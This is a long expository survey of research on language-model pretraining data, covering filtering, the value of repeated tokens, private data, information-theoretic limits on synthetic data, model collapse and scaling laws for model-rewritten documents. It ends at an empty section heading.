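DataComp-LM's filters reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which would take about four passes over a set of that size. Forecasts of when text will run out allow up to a fivefold increase in the stock for such repetition. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. They describe a model's error as

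L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated ones. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs, except for η, which is the value of a repeated token. It starts at 1, as good as new, and falls with every pass:

η = (R/r)(1 − e^(−r/R)),

where r is the number of extra passes. However many passes the model makes, repetition never adds more than the equivalent of R fresh copies of the data.

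R shrinks as models grow. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted values give an R of about 4, which makes four extra passes worth about two and a half fresh copies. The same formula gives an R of about 1.5 for 7 billion parameters, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 600 million. If it holds, the fivefold allowance is too high for large models, and the common rule that four passes are about right would apply only to models with around 3 billion parameters and a typical amount of data for their size.

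Because repeating the same text helps less each time, a developer with plenty of computing power may do better to keep low-quality text than to filter it out. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. Filtering helped small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version once they had trained long enough. Even documents with randomly shuffled words improved the larger models. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn something from seeing "France" and "Paris" in the same document.

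However, the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so its models saw the same few pages repeatedly, and the experiment tests the effect of scarce data as much as the effect of junk. Mohri and colleagues also relied mainly on how well the models predicted text, the measure on which Nait Saada and colleagues found filters to be weakest. For the web as a whole, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens might overtake training on a moderately filtered version only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly nine million times what DataComp-LM's 7-billion-parameter model took to train.

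Strict selection also narrows the range of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has more text about education and history than the dataset it came from, and less about business, law, film and travel. Models trained on it are better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting most of the general web and Reddit. In *CuraWeb*'s comparison, training on FineWeb-Edu gave good results on textbook-style questions but only 28% on MMLU, compared with 39% for training on DataComp-LM's dataset.

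A last problem is that developers choose filters by their effect on the same few tests. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the best reference set for improving accuracy on ARC-Easy, the test they used most, was ARC-Easy itself. Li, Fang and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in picking training data, so "high quality" in this research largely means whatever raises the scores. They checked that their gains on two tests did not come from leaked questions, by removing the overlaps and training again. But a filter can favour a test's style and subjects without letting through any of its questions.

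### What private data contains

Filtering can only change how much weight is given to text already on the web, while private data adds new documents, along with knowledge and skills that may have no public source. What private data could add depends on the kind of data.

Experts rarely publish how they reached an answer. A mathematical paper gives the finished proof but leaves out the approaches that failed and the small case that suggested the one that worked. A developer can pay a mathematician to write down those steps. Training on them may help, since the model in experiments by Abreu and colleagues combined facts much better when it wrote out the intermediate step. That model supplied the step itself, but a model can also learn from human examples which steps are worth writing. Experts can also write grading criteria. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give points for asking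 how long the pain has lasted and deduct points for failing to mention emergency care. Public text contains many answers to such questions but seldom itemises what makes one better than another.

Licensed archives hold newspapers, books and journals that are behind a paywall or were never online. They offer edited text and many facts about obscure subjects. The mixture experiment in DataComp-LM suggests they may not help much on general tests, since adding books and other reputable public sources made a well-filtered dataset slightly worse. But those tests cover few of the rare facts that would make an archive useful. Training may not be the best way to use those facts. Kotha and colleagues got much more out of *Gray's Anatomy* by letting the model look passages up than by training on it.

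Company code differs from public code more in the material that accompanies it than in its language. A firm may have a system of millions of lines that hundreds of people have changed over decades, along with bug reports, reviewers' objections and records of what broke after each change. Public projects have some of this material, but it rarely covers the internal systems of a bank or an airline. A model could learn from these records how engineers find and repair faults, while a finished program contains only the repaired version.

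Records of users show what people want from a model and which of its answers they accept. The web is a poor guide to this, since only 2.7% of web text is conversation, according to DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). A larger share of conversational data improved the company's models, but the benefit soon levelled off. Acceptances and rejections may be more valuable than the conversations, because they record the tacit knowledge that Cunningham described. For example, a programmer can often tell that a suggestion is wrong without being able to write the right one. But these judgments cannot serve as a verifier, because people accept answers that look right and ask about things they do not know, where they are least able to judge.

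Of these kinds of data, only laboratory measurements have content that does not come from a human author. A journal article reports a selection of results, usually the successful ones, with the author's interpretation. The instrument's records also include the failures and the unexplained readings. A model that learns to predict these records is imitating the behaviour of a material or a cell, so the ceiling argument does not apply to it in the usual way. The model could find a regularity that the scientists had missed, as in the example of Venus, but it might not be able to state that regularity in words.

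### How little developers have published

To isolate the effect of private data, a researcher would have to train two models by the same method on the same amount of text and give only one of them the private data. Few such experiments are public. As Penedo and colleagues note, developers often treat their choice of pretraining data as a trade secret, and even those that release their models, such as Meta and Mistral, seldom release the training data. The claims above about what each kind of data could teach are therefore mostly inferred from what the data contain.

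A 2024 comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues comes closest to measuring what private human data add. Their model, trained entirely on public datasets, scored 57.1 on CORE and 63.7% on MMLU. Among models of similar size with undisclosed training data, Microsoft's Phi-3 had the best CORE score, 61.0, and Alibaba's Qwen-2 had the best MMLU score, 71.9%. Private human data may account for some of the difference, but so may longer training or synthetic text. The comparison also provides little evidence about expert work in medicine or law, because the models were small and the tests were general.

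Companies that sell data publish more, and the size of their claims depends on the comparison they choose. DatologyAI, for example, advertises training up to 7.7 times faster than on RedPajama, a public web dataset the company picked because it was only lightly curated. The figure was 2.7 against the strongest public synthetic dataset it tested. These figures are mainly for text that a model has rewritten.

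## What model-written text can add and what it loses

When people write training text, each new document can include something its author saw or worked out. A model that writes training text has only what it learned from its own training data. A theorem in information theory seems to imply that another model could learn nothing from this text that it could not have learned directly from those data.

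### The data processing inequality

The theorem is about mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X is the result of a fair coin toss and Y is the report of a witness who is always right, I(X;Y) is one bit. If the witness is right 90% of the time, I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits.

Let X be the facts of interest, D a set of training data about them, and Z the model that results from training on D. If the model has no other source of information about X, then

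I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

This is the data processing inequality. In words, no processing of the data can add information about whatever the data describe. The proof splits the information that D and Z together hold about X in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z).

I(X;Z|D) is the information about X that the model would add for someone who already had the data. It is zero because the model comes from the data alone. Since I(X;D|Z) cannot be negative, the inequality follows.

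Suppose a model passes on the report of the witness who is right 90% of the time, but reverses it one time in ten. The model's version is right 82% of the time and holds 0.32 bits of information. A second model that copies the first with the same error rate is right about 76% of the time, and its copy holds 0.20 bits. Better models would lose less, but none could produce a copy with more than the 0.53 bits in the witness's report.

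The objection to synthetic data is that the text a model generates cannot contain more information about the world than its training data did, and a successor trained only on that text cannot contain more than the text does.

The inequality is less restrictive than this suggests. It compares a model with all of its data, not with any one author, so a model can still gain from voting. It also allows one model to learn from another that saw different data. And training usually extracts much less information than the data contain, which is how rephrasings could help Kotha and colleagues' model more than the originals did, even though the facts were the same.

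### Signals from outside the pipeline

The theorem also has a condition, which is that nothing else tells the model about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, build their account of synthetic data on that condition. They call a pipeline closed if a model writes text, a new model trains on it, and nothing enters the loop except random numbers. Writing Zₜ for the model after *t* rounds, the inequality gives

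I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ),

so a closed loop can at best keep what it has. Random sampling produces varied text but no information about the facts.

A pipeline is open if some outside signal S affects which text the model trains on, or how strongly, and S holds information about X that the data do not. The bound then becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D).

Suppose a model proposes twenty recipes for an alloy and a laboratory measures which one produces the strongest metal. A training set that keeps only that recipe contains information about metals that the original twenty did not, because the recipe was selected by measurement. Picking one recipe out of twenty can add at most 4.3 bits, but a laboratory can repeat the process thousands of times. People add information in the same way when they choose the better of two drafts, or post one of a chatbot's answers online and discard the rest.

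The signal has to stay independent of the model. Li, Sun and Deng describe training a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to guess the requirements from the conversation, and each round it trained on its own earlier judgments. It accepted fewer answers every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed. Li, Sun and Deng report no figures for this. The inequality implies only that such a judge would learn nothing more about good answers, not that it would become stricter.

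The criterion works well as a test of whether synthetic data *can* help when the signal comes from experiments or human choices. It works less well for proof checkers, the signals with the best record. Whether a proof is valid follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. If the training data state those rules, as any large collection of text does, someone with unlimited time could work out every verdict from the data. I(X;S|D) is then zero, and by the criterion the proof checker adds nothing. But the checker does add the result of work that the model has not done. Shannon's information theory, from which the inequality comes, does not count such work.

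### What computation can add

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm can both be described briefly, but the trained program plays better than any person, and what it learned takes megabytes to store. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by the standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since everything it learned follows from the rules. But for anyone with limited computing power, having the rules is very different from having the result of thousands of hours of play.

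They propose a measure that takes the limit into account. Imagine sending someone a dataset in two parts, first a program that predicts the data and then whatever corrections its predictions need. Among the programs P that run within a time limit T, choose the one that makes the whole message shortest:

P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is now the dataset, and the second term is the expected length of the corrections. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the chosen program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The expected length of its corrections, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that looks random to an observer with that much time.

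The string 010101… needs a short program and no corrections, so both quantities are small. A record of coin tosses needs long corrections, but its epiplexity is also small because it has no pattern for a program to describe. The output of a good random-number generator looks the same as coin tosses to an observer who doesn't have the starting number, even though a short program produced it. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains many patterns that the observer can find.

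In practice the program is a neural network, and its file size would overstate what it has learned. So Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, which plots the model's prediction penalty during training. They take the penalty on each batch of data just before the model trains on it, subtract the finished model's penalty on the same batch, and add up the differences. The total is roughly the area between the curve and its final level.

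If the penalty falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the area is three million bits. If it falls steadily from 10 to 1 within the first 10,000 tokens and stays there, the area is only 45,000 bits, although the model ends up predicting the data much better. If the penalty never changes, the area is zero. This method is a shortcut. A more rigorous one usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

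The simplest experiment uses cellular automata. A row of 64 cells, each on or off, changes in steps, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows, ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models learned everything there was to learn almost immediately. With rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, they made no progress. With rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high.

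The three datasets took the same amount of computation to make and came from programs of almost the same length. In each, the first row fully determines the last, so by Shannon's measure the last row adds no information. Computation can therefore create something for a model to learn, but it can just as easily create noise or trivia. For synthetic data, Finzi and colleagues recommend avoiding transformations that are easy to undo.

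Even rearranging data can help. Researchers trained models on Lichess chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. Working out the position from the moves is routine, while guessing the moves from the position requires some understanding of how games develop. The second format was harder to predict and had higher estimated epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned from it were also clearly better at judging which side had the advantage in a position.

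Another experiment bears on the ceiling argument. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another. The model was given the table with some columns missing, then the sequence. To predict well, it had to infer the missing probabilities from the symbols so far, and it learned to do so. The program had the whole table, so it never had to infer them. This is a simple example of Yudkowsky's claim that text can be harder to predict than to write. A companion experiment shows the limit of the claim. When the model could recover the hidden part only by trying every possibility, the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

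High epiplexity does not guarantee that data will be useful for a given task. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure a model learns, regardless of what that structure is about. In the chess comparison, the two formats led to about the same accuracy on puzzles and differed only in how well the models judged positions. A model could also learn a lot about the rule 54 automaton without getting better at law. The experiments cover automata, chess, images and existing text, and Finzi and colleagues hope that later work will lead to better synthetic text.

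Computation can only work out what follows from information the model already has. AlphaZero could learn so much without outside data because the rules of chess determine everything about chess, including who has won. More computation will not give a model the result of an election held after its training data end, or the boiling point of a compound nobody has measured, unless known physics is enough to calculate it. For facts like these, a pipeline needs outside data.

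### How repeated copying narrows a model

In practice, models trained in a closed loop on model output get worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. The models lose rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

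A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Draw 100 samples from a normal distribution and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Then draw 100 samples from the fitted curve, fit again, and continue. The fitted variance is

v̂ = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the n samples. Samples lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean, so v̂ comes out too small, by an expected factor of (n − 1)/n. With 100 samples that is 0.99. The expected variance falls by 1% a generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

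Most runs lose more variance than that average suggests, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow raise it. In a typical run, about 13% is left. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in each fit, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because chance falls and rises multiply, so a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99%. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is still 99% of the original.

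When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare content disappears first. If one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease and each generation writes 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that the first generation will not mention it. A successor trained only on those documents cannot recover that information. Developers often speed up the loss by sampling at a low temperature or discarding improbable words. Low-temperature sampling let Zhang and colleagues' chess models outplay the players they learned from, because it removed rare blunders. But these methods also remove rare truths, and that loss builds up over many generations.

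Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the training set for the next generation of the model. The new set was the same size as the old one and contained none of the human text. The researchers generated the continuations by searching for highly probable sequences instead of sampling at random, which narrows the output further.

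Over the generations, the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition doubled the perplexity. But the models deteriorated only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original human text, a result that got much less attention than the jackrabbit example.

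### Keeping, editing and checking the data

The simplest remedy is to keep the human text in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) did this and added each model generation's output to it. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), this provably limits how far the models drift, and tests on several kinds of generative model support the result.

Adding each generation's output to the earlier data, instead of replacing that data, can keep errors from growing without limit. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of samples produced by the previous generation. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a new error of the same expected size, and after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate, the hundredth batch is a hundredth of the data and adds a ten-thousandth as much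 expected squared error as the first. The total, as a multiple of the first generation's error, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 however many generations there are.

The same calculation helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the research. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing in human data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* cites that paper's finding that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But studies differ on what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The accumulated batches avoid collapse as Shumailov and colleagues define it, because nothing degenerates, but they fail badly under the 2026 definition.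 Training on 100 batches of human data would have cut the error to a hundredth, whereas the accumulated batches left it slightly higher.

When 0.1% of the training data is model-written, improvement does stop, but it can stop at a very good level. If one sample in a thousand comes from a model that is off by ten units, the average will be off by a hundredth of a unit, however much data the developer collects.

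The amount of human data needed depends on the same distinction. Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, showed that for a family of simple statistical models, a single outside data point may be enough to prevent collapse. Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools* calls the finding hopeful but adds that the models were much simpler than a full AI system. Variation can also be lost even when total collapse is prevented. In the bell-curve example, if one of the 100 samples in every generation is a fresh human one, the expected variance settles at about two-thirds of the original instead of falling to zero.

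Synthetic text can also be made from human text. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on mixtures of human and synthetic text and found that models trained on a larger synthetic share performed worse. The synthetic text used certain word sequences far too often. The researchers then changed individual tokens in human documents instead of generating whole documents, which produced better models. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, this method keeps the error below a fixed limit. Their finding about synthetic shares may not hold for every kind of synthetic text, since DatologyAI reports gains from mixing in rewritten documents.

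Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that checking synthetic text before training on it can also prevent collapse. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) summarises that result and two later ones that qualify it. Yi and colleagues found in 2025 that an outside verifier brought early gains, but these levelled off or reversed unless the verifier was perfectly reliable. Qiao and colleagues showed in 2026 that biased data selection can even speed up collapse. A biased checker pushes the text in the same direction every generation, while random mistakes partly cancel out.

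Some methods use neither human data nor an outside check. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, filter a model's output by its own confidence and prove that this can prevent collapse in the setting they analyse. Their result is consistent with the data processing inequality, which rules out gains in a closed loop but allows a model to hold steady. The preprint *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a method that skips, during training, every token to which the model already gives more than a chosen probability, so that the model learns from the less predictable parts of the text. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in which models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse. Parker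 notes that the method delays collapse but does not remove it.

Sumit and colleagues tested several of these remedies on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and measured both its accuracy and its confidence. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 questions and then trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But it became more confident overall, and its accuracy on the 20% of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

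Sumit and colleagues trace the rise in confidence to two choices in the training. The model trained on each answer twice, and the program that sampled the answers left out improbable words. If a model takes one small training step on true samples from its own distribution, the expected change is zero, since it is already the best predictor of its own output. With both choices in place, the variety of the answers fell by 60% over four rounds. When they removed both, the variety stayed flat, though they ran this version only once. Keeping only the model's most confident answers made its overconfidence worse, also in a single run. This is a limited warning about self-verification, because Fu and colleagues' proof concerns collapse, not the reliability of a model's confidence. Replacing half the answers with human reference answers made the model too cautious instead.

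### Whether developers meet the conditions

Severe collapse requires that model output replace human text, that nobody can filter it with an independent check, and that the process run for many generations with samples that are small or leave out improbable text. Developers who have described their methods instead keep the human text and check what they add to it, as Transformer reports. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls keeping real human data in the mix the standard remedy. Skai's *Τα μοντέλα AI θα αρχίσουν να «κανιβαλίζουν» τον εαυτό τους*, a Greek press report on Roudi's work, states that nobody has yet seen full collapse in a deployed system.

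The web is harder to control, because developers do not choose what people publish. Ahrefs, a company that makes search marketing tools, analysed 900,000 English-language web pages in 2025. ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk for enterprise AI?* reports that Ahrefs estimated models alone had written about 2.5% of the pages, while 71.7% mixed human and model-written text. A mixed page may be a chatbot's article with a human headline or a human article with one polished paragraph, so these figures are compatible with almost any share of model-written words. They do not necessarily contradict the estimate Stanford HAI cites, that models write more than half of new content.

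On the web, model-written text is closer to accumulating alongside human text than to replacing it. Crawls from before chatbots still exist. People also choose and edit some of the model-written text they publish, which adds information from outside the model, though a spam site that posts everything its model writes adds none. Human text about recent events does become scarcer. Shumailov and colleagues expect this to favour companies that crawled the web early or have records of real people using their products.

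Villalobos told Transformer that existing filters should remove low-quality model-written text along with other junk. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that quality classifiers favour Wikipedia's style, which is a reason to doubt this. A filter with that bias could let in more model-written text instead of less. It would also favour the same style in every generation, which is the kind of biased selection that Qiao and colleagues warn about.

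Milder losses are more likely than outright collapse, and outsiders could easily miss them. Developers can check code and mathematics independently of the model, but they often rely on another language model to judge essays or advice, perhaps one trained on similar text. The leading companies do not publish how much of their training data is synthetic or how many generations of models it has passed through. Most public tests measure accuracy on common questions, so they would show little if a model had lost rare facts. They would have shown almost nothing wrong with the model that Sumit and colleagues trained.

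## Training on human documents rewritten by a model

A developer can avoid much of the drift of a closed loop by giving the model a human document each time and asking for another version of it. This rewrite should keep the document's content and change only its form. Developers mix rewrites with human text for pretraining. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the training text should be rewritten, and whether a model trained on rewrites can outperform the rewriter, the model that produced them.

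### From a web page to an FAQ

Their rewriters received a web page and an instruction to turn it into an FAQ, a tutorial, a table or a worked mathematics problem. One page said that bioelectric therapy treats pain by blocking pain signals and prompting the body to produce endorphins. It advised against the therapy for people who have a pacemaker, are pregnant, or have a blood clot or a bacterial infection.

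A rewriter with a billion parameters turned a page about a therapy into a tidy FAQ. Its answer on who should avoid the therapy mentioned pacemakers and pregnancy but left out clots and infections. Another answer denied that the therapy works through endorphins. The page's table of contents had an entry for side effects, but the page never described any, so the rewriter made some up, including brain injury. The same rewriter turned a page about the Hoover Institution into a tutorial. The page quoted a 1959 statement, and the tutorial gave 1959 as the year the Institution was founded.

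Roberts and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the errors and did not measure how common they are. They also used a more capable rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model from Hugging Face. When asked for an FAQ based on the therapy page, it returned a single sentence, which added the claim that the therapy reduces inflammation.

### Writing with and without a source

Early projects mostly generated synthetic pretraining text without source documents. In 2023 the TinyStories project trained very small models on simple stories written by GPT-4, and Microsoft's phi series extended the idea to textbook-style lessons. According to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, by the data-curation company DatologyAI, phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times larger after training on a mixture of synthetic and web text.

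A model that writes a textbook from a topic or an outline has to supply the facts from memory, so gaps and mistakes in its knowledge carry over into the text. A model that rewrites an existing document takes the facts from that document and can be much smaller. Microsoft added rewriting for Phi-4, and DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using rewrites or gaining from them.

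Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They had the same 7-billion-parameter model rewrite Common Crawl pages and write textbooks from outlines based on the crawl. Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on the crawl, and training on textbooks alone was notably worse. But at the larger data budgets, a model trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds crawl reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than a model trained only on the crawl. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the crawl alone after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

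A comparison by DatologyAI suggests that much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks comes from packing more information into each token. DatologyAI trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of selected web text plus another 10 billion tokens that differed between models. Adding Cosmopedia, a public collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, gave an average test score of 47.1%. Adding plain summaries of the same web text gave 46.7%, and repeating the web text gave 45.5%.

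### A scaling law for rewrites

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used. Roberts and colleagues extend a standard one to cover rewrites:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T).

L is the error in bits per byte (the prediction penalty in bits divided by the text's length in bytes), so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, R the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T the number of human tokens available. The first two terms come from the standard law and work as they did in the formula for repeated text.

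E(R) is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R).

The formula splits the test text into a portion that human training text covers better, of size λₙ, and a portion that rewrites cover better, of size λₛ. ρₙ is how common the first portion is in the rewrites relative to human text, and ρₛ is how common the second is in human text relative to the rewrites. As R rises, rewrites replace human text in the mixture, so the error from the λₙ term rises and the error from the λₛ term falls. With the fitted values, E(R) is 0.806 without rewrites, 0.723 when 32% of the text is rewritten and 0.790 when all of it is.

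If the test text had the same distribution as the human training text, the best share of rewrites would be zero, as the ceiling argument implies. The test text came from Paloma, a collection of 16 sources that includes Wikipedia, Twitter, 4chan and program code, while the human training text was FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text described earlier. The fitted best share stayed at zero for Wikipedia and two general web sources throughout the range of the smaller experiments, but it was far higher for code. Much of the benefit therefore comes from moving the training text closer to kinds of writing that FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks.

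The last term is a penalty for repeating human text:

F(R, D, T) = P(1 − R)^s · max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1).

P and s are fitted constants, and (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the human text. If half of 40 billion training tokens are rewrites and only 5 billion human tokens exist, the model makes four passes over the human text, three of which are repeats. The penalty disappears when human text is plentiful.

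Rewriting also takes computing power, so the total cost in arithmetic operations is

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD,

where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The rewriter takes two operations per parameter to read each source token and two more to write each new one, assuming that rewrites are as long as their sources. Dividing the cost of rewriting by the cost of training gives an overhead of (2/3) · R · Nᵣ/N.

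With a rewriter of 1.71 billion parameters and a rewrite share of 32%, rewriting adds about 1.7% to the computation needed to train a model with 21.9 billion parameters. For a model with 0.3 billion parameters, it adds about 120%, which is more than the training itself takes. The law rests on the assumption that a given share of rewrites lowers the error by the same amount at every scale, and the measurements roughly fit this over a 3,333-fold range of computing power. Because the relative overhead falls as models grow, the best share of rewrites rises from below 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²².

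### Can a model pass its rewriter?

To test the forecast, Roberts and colleagues trained four models with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each, varying only the share of rewrites. Each run used about 10²² operations, 33 times more than the largest run used to make the forecast. The version of SmolLM2-1.7B tuned to follow instructions produced the rewrites. The last column of the table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and the other columns give errors in bits per byte.

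| Model | 16 text sources | Mathematics | Code | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| Rewrites only | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| The rewriter | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

As predicted, the model with 32% rewrites had the lowest error of the four on the text sources, and its error was within 1.1% of the forecast. It predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than its rewriter did, with about a tenth of the computing power used to train the rewriter. Its average error was still slightly higher than the rewriter's (0.983 against 0.972), and its error on the program code source was much higher (0.694 against 0.511).

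The model trained only on human text already beat the rewriter on six sources. Adding rewrites to the training data led to wins on four more, by 0.002 to 0.008 bits per byte. Instruction tuning had also made the rewriter worse at predicting ordinary text. Before that tuning, the rewriter averaged 0.943 bits per byte, and the model trained with 32% rewrites beat that earlier version on only three sources.

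The comparison of computing power can also mislead, because a large model trained briefly can easily be better at some things than a small one trained for a long time. The new model had 13 times as many parameters as its rewriter, but the rewriter had trained on about 145 times as much text (11 trillion tokens). The one-tenth figure leaves out the computing power used to train the rewriter. The result refutes the idea that a rewriter's own error is a hard limit for models trained on its output, but it is weak evidence that repeating the process would produce ever better models.

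The results on mathematics and code look more like distillation, in which one model is trained on the output of a stronger one. SmolLM2, the rewriter, had been trained on collections of mathematics and code that FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. Training on rewrites alone halved the error on code, but the model never caught up with SmolLM2. The fitted law predicts that catching up on code would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, nearly four times as many as SmolLM2's own training took.

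### Rewriting when human text is scarce

A company training the most capable model so far has no stronger model to rewrite its training documents. Roberts and colleagues simulated this situation with only 5 billion tokens of human text. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over this text. They then taught it to rewrite documents with 7 million tokens of examples, which GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, had made from 1,000 of the documents. The rewriter then produced as many different versions of the 5 billion tokens as each experiment needed.

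The rewriters were weak. Two language models acting as judges preferred SmolLM2's versions to every rewriter's, and even the 3-billion-parameter rewriter would have won only 39% of comparisons. Yet at every size, the best mixture of human text and rewrites gave a lower error than the best run on human text alone.

The largest budget was enough for 24 passes over the human text. A 3-billion-parameter model that used all of it to repeat the human text overfitted badly and ended with an error of 1.512. Its best saved version, from earlier in training, had an error of 1.241. A model whose training text was 71% rewrites ended at about 1.165. It made just under five passes over the human text and one pass over 58 billion tokens of rewrites.

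These models also beat their rewriters, but each rewriter was trained on the human text for only one pass, so the comparison with models trained on repeated human text is more informative. The rewriters contained little information beyond the same 5 billion tokens, so most of the gain over repetition must have come from learning more of what those tokens already contained, which the data processing inequality allows. When the budget was enough for only three passes, the best share of rewritten text for the 3-billion-parameter model was 13%. On multiple-choice questions, training on human text alone gave better results up to a budget of six passes.

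Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, had earlier tried to get more out of scarce text by training the rewriter as well as the model. Their method, SynPro, rewards the rewriter for clear writing, faithfulness to the source, and text that helps the model being trained. Small models judge quality and faithfulness. When the model stops improving, SynPro trains the rewriter again and produces a new batch aimed at what the model has yet to learn.

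The researchers tested SynPro on models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, using a tenth of the optimal amount of human text. Matching the gains from SynPro would have taken 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh human tokens as matching the gains from repeating the text. The two larger models trained with SynPro scored higher than models trained only on fresh human text.

Yu and Xiong caution that this last comparison is uneven. They used instruction tasks to decide which rewrites would help and tested the models on questions, so some of the advantage may come from matching the format of the tests. Their rewriter also began as a model that had been trained on far more than the human text in the experiment. The reward for faithfulness is meant to keep that extra knowledge out of the rewrites, but it depends on a judge that matched its reference labels 95% of the time.

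### Why the studies disagree

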